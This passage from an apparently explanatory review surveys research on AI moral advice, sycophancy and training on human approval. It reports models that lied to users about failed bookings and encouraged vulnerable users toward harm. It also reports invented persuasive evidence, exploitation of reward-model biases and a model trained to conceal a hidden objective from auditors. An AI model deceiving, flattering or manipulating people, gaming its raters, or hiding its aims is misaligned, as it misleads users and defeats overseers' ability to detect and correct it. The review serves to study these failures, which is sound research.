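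After the rewriting, the error rate of one judge, Qwen3-8B, rose only from 36.7% to 37.1%. Its error rate on the unaltered answers was also 37.1% in later rounds, so the rise could easily be noise. Rewriting the answers to exploit a preference for length instead raised the rate to 43.5%. The test questions covered general knowledge, logic, math and code, where there is little for a display of virtue to excuse, so moral licensing could still affect how judges rate moral advice.

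The list also includes "compassion fade", but there the term means favoring answers that mention well-known AI models and has nothing to do with the number of victims.

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models for the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to think better of people's character because someone has wronged them. The models read about Lucia, a student who lets a classmate use her iPad. They rated her character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale in the version where the classmate breaks it. Earlier research on people found an increase of about 0.5 points.

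The study was small, with ten valid answers per model for each version of a single story. In a second story, about an assault, two of the models gave the woman the top score even when nothing had happened to her, so the score could not rise. Still, these models were giving ratings instead of money, and harm to a person changed their judgment of something unrelated to the harm. No one has tested whether an answer that describes a victim would also get a higher score.

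### Less human, but not always less biased

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, seem to contradict the claim that tuning amplifies human biases. They collected about 26 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments and measured how well different models predicted them. Base models predicted people's responses better than the versions developers had trained further. The average difference was small (d = 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models), but it has been growing. For Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

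The two findings can both be true, because Binz and colleagues measured overall similarity to people and did not estimate the size of any moral bias. They suggest that reasoning training may replace human shortcuts with correct answers, which would make a model less human-like by removing biases. But a model can also become less human-like by having a bias more strongly than people do. The best estimates put the identifiable victim effect in people close to zero, so a model that reliably gives Rokia an extra dollar is behaving less like a person.

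Developers therefore cannot assume that an appeal with no effect on human raters will also have no effect on an AI judge, or that one judge's results apply to another, even one from the same company. In Raiyan's first experiment, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B strongly favored the identified child, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B showed no significant preference.

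## Experiments in which people judge or follow AI moral advice

People often rate AI moral advice above advice from other people, even a professional ethicist. But their ratings poorly predict whether the advice changes what they think or do. In one experiment, people rated an AI adviser far above a human one, yet their donations were about the same after talking to either. In another, people trusted an AI adviser less than a human one, but its advice changed their minds just as much.

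Approval is enough for an exploit to spread through training, but how much harm it does depends on whether users act on the advice.

### Ratings above an ethicist's

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people judged advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

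According to the preprint, as quoted in Scientific American, language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The word "perceived" in the published title is safer, because the dilemmas had no agreed answers. The ratings therefore measure approval, and raters may have been responding partly to the writing.

A similar dispute concerns an earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, in which raters preferred GPT-4's explanations of why acts were right or wrong to explanations by people. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* points out that undergraduates wrote the human explanations, and argues that GPT-4's style explains its higher ratings.

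Raters also differ in the style they like. Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco (2025), in *Your Mileage May Vary*, found that people's preferences among AI answers to dilemmas varied with their demographic background and level of empathy. Features such as forceful verbs and tentative phrasing predicted the differences between groups. Tentative phrasing can be useful when it reflects real doubt. But if a developer's raters come mainly from one group, the developer could mistake that group's taste in wording for a judgment about moral quality.

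### Higher ratings, similar donations

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, measured approval and conduct in the same experiment. Participants entered a real lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the choice in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it in a live chat with another participant, and some had no discussion.

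People rated the AI's advice much higher in quality than the human advice (d = 0.89) and rated the AI as more trustworthy (d = 0.92). By the conversion used earlier, a random person advised by the AI would give a higher quality rating than a random person advised by a human about 74% of the time. But the average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the experiment could have missed an effect of a few pounds.

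The higher ratings may have been partly deserved. The AI wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers, gave more facts about the charity and explained its recommendations more often. But it also affirmed what the person was planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. For both kinds of adviser, people who saw more agreement and reassurance in the advice tended to find the adviser less manipulative. Asking raters whether an answer feels manipulative may therefore be a weak check on sycophancy.

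The advice may explain why donations changed so little. When advisers named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. When the researchers asked the AI what it would do with the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model adapted its advice to each user's views. A model's own donations, which Raiyan measured in the experiments with Rokia, may therefore be a poor guide to what it would advise a user to give.

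### Less trust, equal influence

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), participants read AI-written advice on everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a human philosopher. Participants rated the adviser labeled human as more trustworthy, but the advice shifted their judgments equally under both labels.

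In a second study, participants used a real AI model that the researchers had set up to give either sensible advice or inappropriate, rambling advice. The quality of this early advice did not affect how much the model's later advice persuaded them. In a third study, recommendations with good reasons were no more persuasive than those without reasons, though absurd reasons may have made recommendations less persuasive.

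Landes and colleagues think people only check whether each reply seems good enough. If raters do the same, they may miss incomplete reasoning. But the experiments measured changes in moral judgment, and good reasons could still raise an answer's score without making it more persuasive.

An earlier study, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, found that ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on how the researchers worded the question. Participants' judgments tended to follow the advice they read. However, the analysis included only the 41% of participants who later correctly identified both the adviser and the advice, so the result may not hold for people who read less carefully.

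### Flattering advice about a quarrel

The strongest evidence that sycophantic advice can do harm comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

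Maier and colleagues object that Reddit users are expected to be argumentative, which makes the models look more sycophantic by comparison. Cheng and colleagues report that their result also held when they used judgments from paid online workers. Maier and colleagues' own experiment had no Reddit users, and the AI still affirmed people more often than human advisers did.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that did one or the other. After the live chat, people whose model had endorsed them rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.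 The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote messages to the other person, 50% of those who got the endorsing reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who got the critical one.

People also rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Some participants called it "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, the researchers labeled the reply as coming from either a person or an AI. As in Landes and colleagues' study, people rated the supposed human higher, but the label did not change how much the reply influenced them.

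These results may involve moral licensing. The 2025 version of the paper suggests that undeserved affirmation can give people a false sense of moral credentials. That could explain why participants felt less need to apologize. But they may also have felt less need because they had come to believe they did nothing wrong, and the experiments did not separate the two explanations.

### AI advice that moderated people's choices

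Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They asked 1,510 American adults to make ten decisions each from a set of 30. Some were moral, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, and others involved investments, forecasts or probability. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot for a few minutes. In some conversations the chatbot was an ordinary one, and in others it had an added instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

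The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, but it made people's choices less extreme. Among people who decided alone, the final choices of those leaning in opposite directions differed by about 1.03 standard deviations on average. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The effect was similar for moral and non-moral decisions. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap.

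Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. The chatbot made people's answers more accurate on tasks that had a correct answer, which supports this explanation. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the narrowing almost disappeared.

On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, although this difference was only marginally significant.

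### Why the two studies seem to clash

Cheng and colleagues compared a model that endorsed people with one that criticized them, but had no group that received neutral advice or none. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from endorsement making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them doubt themselves. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot changed people's choices, while the more sycophantic one left them about the same as they would have been without advice. If the same thing happened in the quarrels, the main harm from sycophancy would be that people missed a chance to reconsider.

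In both studies, people stayed closer to their original view after more sycophantic advice than after less sycophantic advice. The results conflict only if we read Cheng and colleagues' result as a comparison with getting no advice.

Another way to reconcile the ratings is that people may prefer agreement to criticism but not want more flattery than current chatbots give them. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may be close to the level of flattery users like best. That would limit how far approval rewards sycophancy, but the preferred level could still be too high for good advice.

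The subject of the advice probably also matters. Admitting fault in a quarrel threatens a person's self-image, while changing a forecast or an investment usually does not. A chatbot also gets only one side of a quarrel, which isn't a problem when it explains the odds of a lottery. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects when a person's identity or ego is involved. Their moral tasks do little to rule this out, because splitting $3 with a stranger is very different from apologizing to a friend.

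The studies also differed in how many kinds of chatbot each participant used. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants talked to both kinds over several decisions, which gave them a chance to notice excessive flattery, while Cheng and colleagues' participants saw only one. If this difference explains the ratings, annotators who read many answers may penalize flattery more than a user who rates one conversation.

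Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral model because people often took neutral replies as implicit agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) included one in a three-week trial with 1,364 people who discussed personal topics. Compared with the neutral model, the sycophantic one brought people's willingness to seek advice from AI slightly closer to their willingness to ask friends and family (d = 0.19). People seemed drawn to it because they felt understood, not because it made them more certain.

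### Stories, moral language and facts

A model could win people over with information instead of flattery or a moving story. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods in conversations between 76,977 British adults and 19 AI models. Each model tried to move a person toward a set position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers gave the model one of eight instructions, including a basic one to be as persuasive as possible.

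The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. No other instruction, including the one to tell stories, beat the basic one by more than 1.4 points. Moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own moral values) and deep canvassing (asking about the listener's experiences and listening without judging) both did significantly worse than the basic instruction.

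Methods that led models to make more factual claims also tended to be more persuasive, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. People may therefore respond to apparent evidence whether or not it is true, and a rater who doesn't check the claims could reward invented figures.

This is some evidence that a story doesn't persuade people more than a comparison of the facts, but it concerns political opinions, and the model told to tell stories may have told them badly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than even champion debaters on social and political issues, and tests whether its advantage comes from supplying more information than a person can.

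Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested charity appeals. Participants read six short social media posts for cancer charities, half written by people and half by GPT-4.5, without knowing who had written which. They rated how persuasive each post was and could divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. In the first study, the human writers had academic training in behavioral science. In the second, they were ordinary Americans competing for a cash prize. The table shows the averages for each post.

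| Human writers | Rating of AI posts (1–7) | Rating of human posts (1–7) | Share of bonus to AI posts | Share of bonus to human posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in behavioral science | 5.09 | 4.84 | 14.2% | 12.7% |
| Ordinary Americans | 4.81 | 4.46 | 13.3% | 10.5% |

Here, approval and donations moved in the same direction, although a person's rating of a post correlated only moderately with the amount donated (about 0.34 to 0.38). The posts competed for the same ten cents, so the sums were tiny and we can't tell whether AI appeals would raise the total given.

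The AI posts used more moral and positive emotional language than the human ones, but they also used longer words and a more varied vocabulary. Caffier and colleagues did not vary these features separately, so any of them could explain the higher ratings. The experiment also did not compare the AI with professional fundraisers.

### Rhetorical misalignment

Advice can also lead someone to a worse decision when every fact in it is correct. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, call this rhetorical misalignment. They define it by comparing two readers, one who makes perfectly rational use of the AI's information and one who responds as people actually do:

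value lost = R* − R

Rhetorical misalignment occurs when the actual reader's average payoff (R) is lower than the rational reader's average payoff (R*) from their decisions.

Suppose a treatment is worth 1 if it works, −1 if it fails and 0 if the doctor doesn't give it. It works for 80% of patients in one group and 30% in another group of the same size. A doctor who can't tell the groups apart would treat everyone, for an average payoff of 0.10. If an AI model helped tell them apart, a rational doctor would treat only the first group, and the average would rise to 0.30. Now suppose the AI stresses the 20% failure rate, and this scares doctors out of treating a quarter of the first group. The wording lowers the average by 0.075, to 0.225. The doctors still do better than they would without the AI, so advice can be rhetorically misaligned even when it is helpful overall.

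The rational reader in this definition uses everything the AI knows, so an answer can also cause a loss by leaving something out. The definition would therefore cover the story answer to the $10,000 question, which omits the figures. But someone has to decide what each outcome is worth before the loss can be measured. If the user would still pay for the operation after seeing every figure, the story answer may have caused her no loss by her own standards.

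Cheng, Chan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a doctor who reads either that 70% of patients improve or that 30% experience adverse effects. They treat these as the same data, but a patient can fail to improve without being harmed, or improve and still have side effects.

### What the clinical experiment measured

Cheng, Chan and colleagues collected 939 judgments from 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Each person answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight AI models and could then change the answer. Average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Across the models, an average of 2.81% of judgments changed from right to wrong, ranging from zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6% for a small open model. There were only about 117 judgments per model on average, so a few cases could shift these rates considerably.

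Some of the harmful changes may have happened because people believed the model's wrong answer, not because of its wording. People who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one 10.3% of the time when the model's answer was wrong. They still switched to a wrong one 5.6% of the time when the model's answer was right, and those cases are better candidates for rhetorical misalignment. But people sometimes change a right answer simply because they reconsider the question, and the experiment had no group that reconsidered without reading an AI analysis.

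The researchers inferred biases from the reasons people gave for changing their answers. One person gave up a correct answer after the AI warned that earwax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss, even though the patient reported hearing well. The researchers read this as loss aversion, the tendency to weigh possible losses more heavily than equal gains, but it could also be ordinary medical caution.

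In 58.9% of the coded cases, participants deferred to the AI as a reliable or expert source. This was the most common pattern, and the researchers link it to authority bias. But deferring to a more accurate source is often sensible, and the models were right in 65% of the trials, while participants' first answers were right less than half the time.

People also gave their reasons after learning the correct answer, so someone who had just found out that a change was a mistake may have looked for something in the AI's text to blame. Cheng, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the stated reasons do not isolate everything that influenced a change.

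They also ran simulations in which AI models played both the rational reader and the biased one, using the same information in different wordings. The two readers' decisions still differed. Simulations like these can compare many wordings cheaply, but they can't establish how often people would be misled, because the researchers instructed one of the simulated readers to reason in a biased way. An experiment to measure that would need to randomly assign people to read the same correct analysis in one of two equivalent wordings, then compare their decisions.

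## Training experiments: what models learn when approval is the goal

In experiments, models trained to win approval have learned to exploit their raters by agreeing with users' mistakes, lying about failed bookings and inventing details about products. But no one has trained a model on approval and then checked whether it more often names victims, omits numbers, uses slanted wording or displays virtue.

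The experiments still help because they show how a model comes to exploit a rater. It might pick up a narrow habit that happened to earn reward, develop a general habit of pleasing raters, or use what it believes about a particular rater.

### History: preference data that favors agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five chat models that are now several generations old. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

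To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human preference data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then used these features to predict which answer the rater had picked, and was right 71% of the time. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most influential features, though raters also favored truthful answers.

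By the earlier calculation, even a six-point advantage could take a feature from 10% of outputs to more than half when the answers are otherwise equally good.

Training had mixed effects. Claude 2's reward model learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. As Claude 2 trained against this reward model, it increasingly slanted its feedback toward what the user liked and more often went along with users who named the wrong author of a poem. But when researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 drafts from an earlier model, the chosen drafts repeated fewer of the users' errors. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before this stage of training, so approval was not the only cause.

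Sharma and colleagues then gave the reward model replies to 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the false reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The false replies were unusually strong because the researchers had selected each from 4,096 drafts. On the $10,000 question, a table of figures might likewise score below the child's story, even if an answer that explained the figures would score above it.

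The mixed results fit a set of separate habits better than one general habit of pleasing people, which should have made the different forms of sycophancy rise together. However, the reward for truthfulness could also have reduced some forms. The study did not test whether Claude 2 used beliefs about its raters.

### Where sycophancy enters

Later work suggests that approval is only part of the explanation. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of small open models. Some had only learned to continue text, some had also learned to imitate good answers, and others had gone through preference training as well.

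Earlier studies mostly counted how often a model changed its answer. Yao and colleagues point out that this count mixes two things, how far a claim moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. They measure both on the same scale:

lead after the claim = lead before the claim − push

The lead is the logarithm of the odds of the model's own answer against the suggested one. The push is the amount by which a claim reduces the lead, and the model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model has a lead of 2 and a claim reduces it by 2.5, so the model switches. After further training, the lead is 4 and the same claim reduces it by 3. The trained model keeps its answer and looks less sycophantic, even though the claim moved it further.

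With this method, the researchers found two behaviors with different origins. Every base model already gave weight to a wrong claim placed before the question, and more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Base models largely did not drop a correct answer because the user objected, but every version trained further did. When the objection named another answer, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. That looks like a general habit of giving way, since a model weighing the evidence would defend its firmest answers more often.

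Some of the versions that gave way had been trained only to imitate good answers, before any preference training. Blank and colleagues, whom Yao and colleagues cite, found that the habit grows mainly during preference training, so both stages may contribute.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, because that person is likely to share the mistake in the question. If they are right, a user who already leans toward the child's operation would be a worse judge of advice about it than an annotator who reads the conversation later.

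### History: approval without correctness

Wrong answers that look right are harder to catch than answers that agree with a user's error. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human feedback made convincing wrong answers more common.

Researchers trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long stories by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. They used a reward model trained on people's judgments of such arguments in one version of the experiment, and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, in another. They also trained DeepSeek-Coder 7B to write programs, rewarding it for passing the two easiest tests, which were similar to the simple tests people had relied on in a pilot study.

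Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. Correctness barely changed in any of the experiments, but evaluators approved more outputs after training, including many more of the wrong ones.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
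|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judged arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the story model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less often in its arguments. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' tests.

The story results need a large correction. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 482. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The model being trained usually lacked the information to find the right answer,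 and the reward model lacked the information to recognize it, so sounding convincing was the main way left to earn reward.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full stories, the newer Llama 3.1 and an instruction to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the new model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the missing text was most of the problem.

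Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the other two versions or the human evaluation. The original evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but the experiment is no longer good evidence that ordinary training would have this effect. The programming result is less affected, since the code cut off only about a third of the problems. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

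The faulty setup resembles moral advice. A rater who doesn't know how many children the nets would save can judge only how convincing the answer sounds, like a reward model that hasn't seen the story. The corrected experiment is encouraging, because correct answers became the easiest way to earn reward once the model and the reward model both had the facts. But the experiment used questions with right answers, and there may be no right answer to the choice between the operation and the nets.

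A narrow habit is enough to explain what Wen and colleagues observed. Training strengthened a style of argument that scored well, and that style also persuaded people. The researchers did not test whether the model's behavior depended on its beliefs about who would judge it.

### Thumbs-up from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from users instead of annotators. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe. AI models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers used Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which suits this feedback because it needs only single answers labeled good or bad.

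The simulated users approved of bad responses, and within a few rounds of training the model learned to give them. Users with an urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs, liked encouragement, so the model encouraged them. Users trying to book a ticket disliked hearing that the booking tool had failed, so the model told them the booking had gone through. On political questions, it learned to agree strongly even with extreme views. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large as the Llama model, also behaved much worse after this training.

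The case closest to the $10,000 question involved users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences, which made users more likely to go ahead. The researchers had arranged for users who went ahead to have a good experience and then rate the conversation highly, which they concede was unrealistic.

Researchers also tested therapy conversations in which they made just 2% of users respond well to harmful encouragement. Short descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The model learned to encourage the vulnerable users while giving everyone else proper advice. The result held even when the descriptions did not call the vulnerable users gullible.

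This matters for the identifiable victim effect, which is close to zero on average. If 2% of users responded to a named child as strongly as people did in the first Rokia experiment, with a d of about 0.9, and nobody else responded, the average d would be about 0.02, which the experiments on donors could not have distinguished from zero. A model that could recognize those users would still gain approval by telling them the child's story. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about paid annotators, so it can learn from their ratings only which appeals work on average.

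Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often gave the harmful models about the same scores as the original, and they showed no difference for the model that targeted 2% of users. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about the failed booking and started talking users out of the trip, for instance by mentioning bad weather. Similarly, if a developer penalized stories about named victims, a model might tell the same story about an unnamed one, such as "a little girl in Mali".

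The model gave different advice when the researchers changed only the description of the user's character, so a habit of encouraging everyone can't explain these results. It may have been using beliefs about the user, or it may have learned to link certain descriptions with encouragement. Its written reasoning often showed a willingness to manipulate users, supposedly for their own good, but the researchers caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. The harmful behavior often spread from one kind of conversation to another, which is evidence for a general habit of pleasing users.

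### Winning over an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to compete for customers, voters and social media users by writing sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages, explained their thoughts and chose one.

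One training method had the model imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict what each person had thought. GPT-4o then checked messages for false or misleading claims. The results for text feedback were:

| Model and task | Comparisons won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
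|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading claims became more common in every case except Llama's social media posts. Populist language in campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behavior in posts also increased. All this happened despite instructions to stay truthful.

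The paper's summary makes the trade-off look tidier than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Its most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, reflects an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts.

The gains carried over to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, almost exactly the simulated audience's rate.

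Deception explains little of that gain. The share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose by only about 0.3 percentage points after training, so even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, deception would account for just 0.3 points of a gain of about six. Most of the gain must have come from something else, which El and Zou did not identify. The model may have written more clearly or appealed to biases that nobody was checking for.

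One post cited as an example of disinformation reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. Because of scope insensitivity, readers would probably hardly react to two more deaths, so this looks more like a careless error than a successful appeal.

Narrow habits could also explain these results, since both methods trained the model to imitate winning messages. But in head-to-head contests, the models trained with text feedback did slightly better on average, by 0.2 points in sales, 1.2 in elections and 1.6 on social media, so learning to predict an audience's thoughts may help a model win. El and Zou did not test whether the models used those predictions when they wrote.

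### Models that know their raters' biases

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested more directly whether a model can use what it knows about a rater (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025). They trained a model on invented documents that described 52 biases in reward models, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. When tested, the model also exploited the other five, which it had only read about, and new biases that it learned about during the test.

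The biases were deliberately odd, such as reward models supposedly liking recipes that contained chocolate. *Diff Mining* (2026) reproduces part of the list. The biases held back for testing include a preference for color words in Spanish answers and for compliments in Chinese ones. A model would be unlikely to satisfy these preferences just by trying to write well.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. An AI judge counted how many of the biases each answer exploited, and direct preference optimization trained the model to favor answers with high counts over those with low counts. The model came to exploit both the trained biases and the five it had only read about. A version trained to imitate the high-scoring answers did not extend the behavior to those five. Learning from comparisons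 between answers may therefore teach a more general strategy than copying high-scoring ones.

The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model exploited several unrelated biases, for example by adding a country's population in parentheses or recommending a movie. This suggests that the behaviors shared a mechanism. After further training to conceal its aim, the model almost never revealed it under automated questioning, so a developer could not rely on asking such a model whether it adds named victims to win raters' approval.

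To exploit a bias that training never rewarded, the model had to use what it had read about its raters, as the late version of o3 did when Højmark and colleagues changed its beliefs about the grader. A collection of narrow habits can't explain this behavior. A general habit of flattery can't explain it either, because nobody would add color words to a Spanish answer to flatter the reader.

The Anthropic researchers taught the model about the biases and then rewarded it for exploiting them. Their experiments show that a model can learn this strategy, but not how often ordinary training would produce it. Training documents can also influence behavior without any reward. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary study, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents discussing a model's tendency to exploit rewards could increase or decrease that tendency,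 even when they contained no examples of it.

No one would need to invent documents about the four moral biases, because psychologists have written about these biases for decades. The models in Raiyan's study could usually describe the identifiable victim effect correctly, but their information may be out of date. A model that accepted the result of the first Rokia experiment would overestimate how much raters favor stories about a named child, and might tell the child's story where it earned no extra approval.

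### What is missing

None of these training experiments measured any of the four moral biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* comes close to proposing such a test. It predicts that annotators under psychological strain will favor answers that immediately acknowledge emotions, and that models trained on their ratings will differ from other models mainly on questions related to trauma. There are no results yet.

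Raiyan's comparison of Llama 3 70B before and after tuning fills a small part of the gap. The tuned model showed a larger identifiable victim effect, but only in its donations, and the comparison can't show that approval caused the difference. Yao and colleagues found that further training makes models hold their answers more firmly, so a larger effect size (d) need not mean that the appeal influenced the model more.

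Researchers could easily improve on that comparison by giving Raiyan's appeals to the OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 models that Yao and colleagues used, because the developers released versions of those models from before and after preference training. A full test would train two copies of a model on the same questions, but only one copy's ratings would include a bonus for naming victims. Researchers would then count how often each copy names victims and how often it leaves out figures when answering new questions.

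| Study | What supplied the approval or training | What the researchers measured | Any of the four moral biases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Human and AI preferences | Agreement with users' errors and tastes | No |
| Wen and colleagues | Reward models and simple program tests | Approval of wrong answers | No |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Harmful encouragement, lies, omissions and political agreement | No |
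| El and Zou | Simulated audiences | Misleading claims, populism and unsafe encouragement | No |
| Marks and colleagues | Simulated reward model | Use of invented reward-model biases | No |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI judge counting invented biases | Use of those biases, and concealment | No |
| Yao and colleagues | Developers' own training | Deference to claims and objections | No |
| Højmark and colleagues | OpenAI's training of o3 | Promise-breaking under different beliefs about the grader | No |
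| Raiyan | Meta's tuning of Llama 3 70B | Donations to a named child and to statistical victims | Identifiable victim effect, in donations only |

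## Reports from deployed systems

Deployed AI models have flattered users, invented life stories to win arguments and pleaded with people not to end a chat. The best-documented case is GPT-4o's flattery after an update in April 2025, which OpenAI traced partly to training on users' approval. No known case clearly involves any of the four moral biases.

Finding the cause of a behavior is also harder in a deployed model, because companies rarely release a second version that differs only in its training. The model may have learned to make an appeal because it won approval. The company may have noticed the appeal and kept it. Or an operator (whoever sets the model up for others to use) may have told it to behave that way.

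### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including the reward for thumbs-up clicks, fresher data and a change to how the model used its memory of past chats. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

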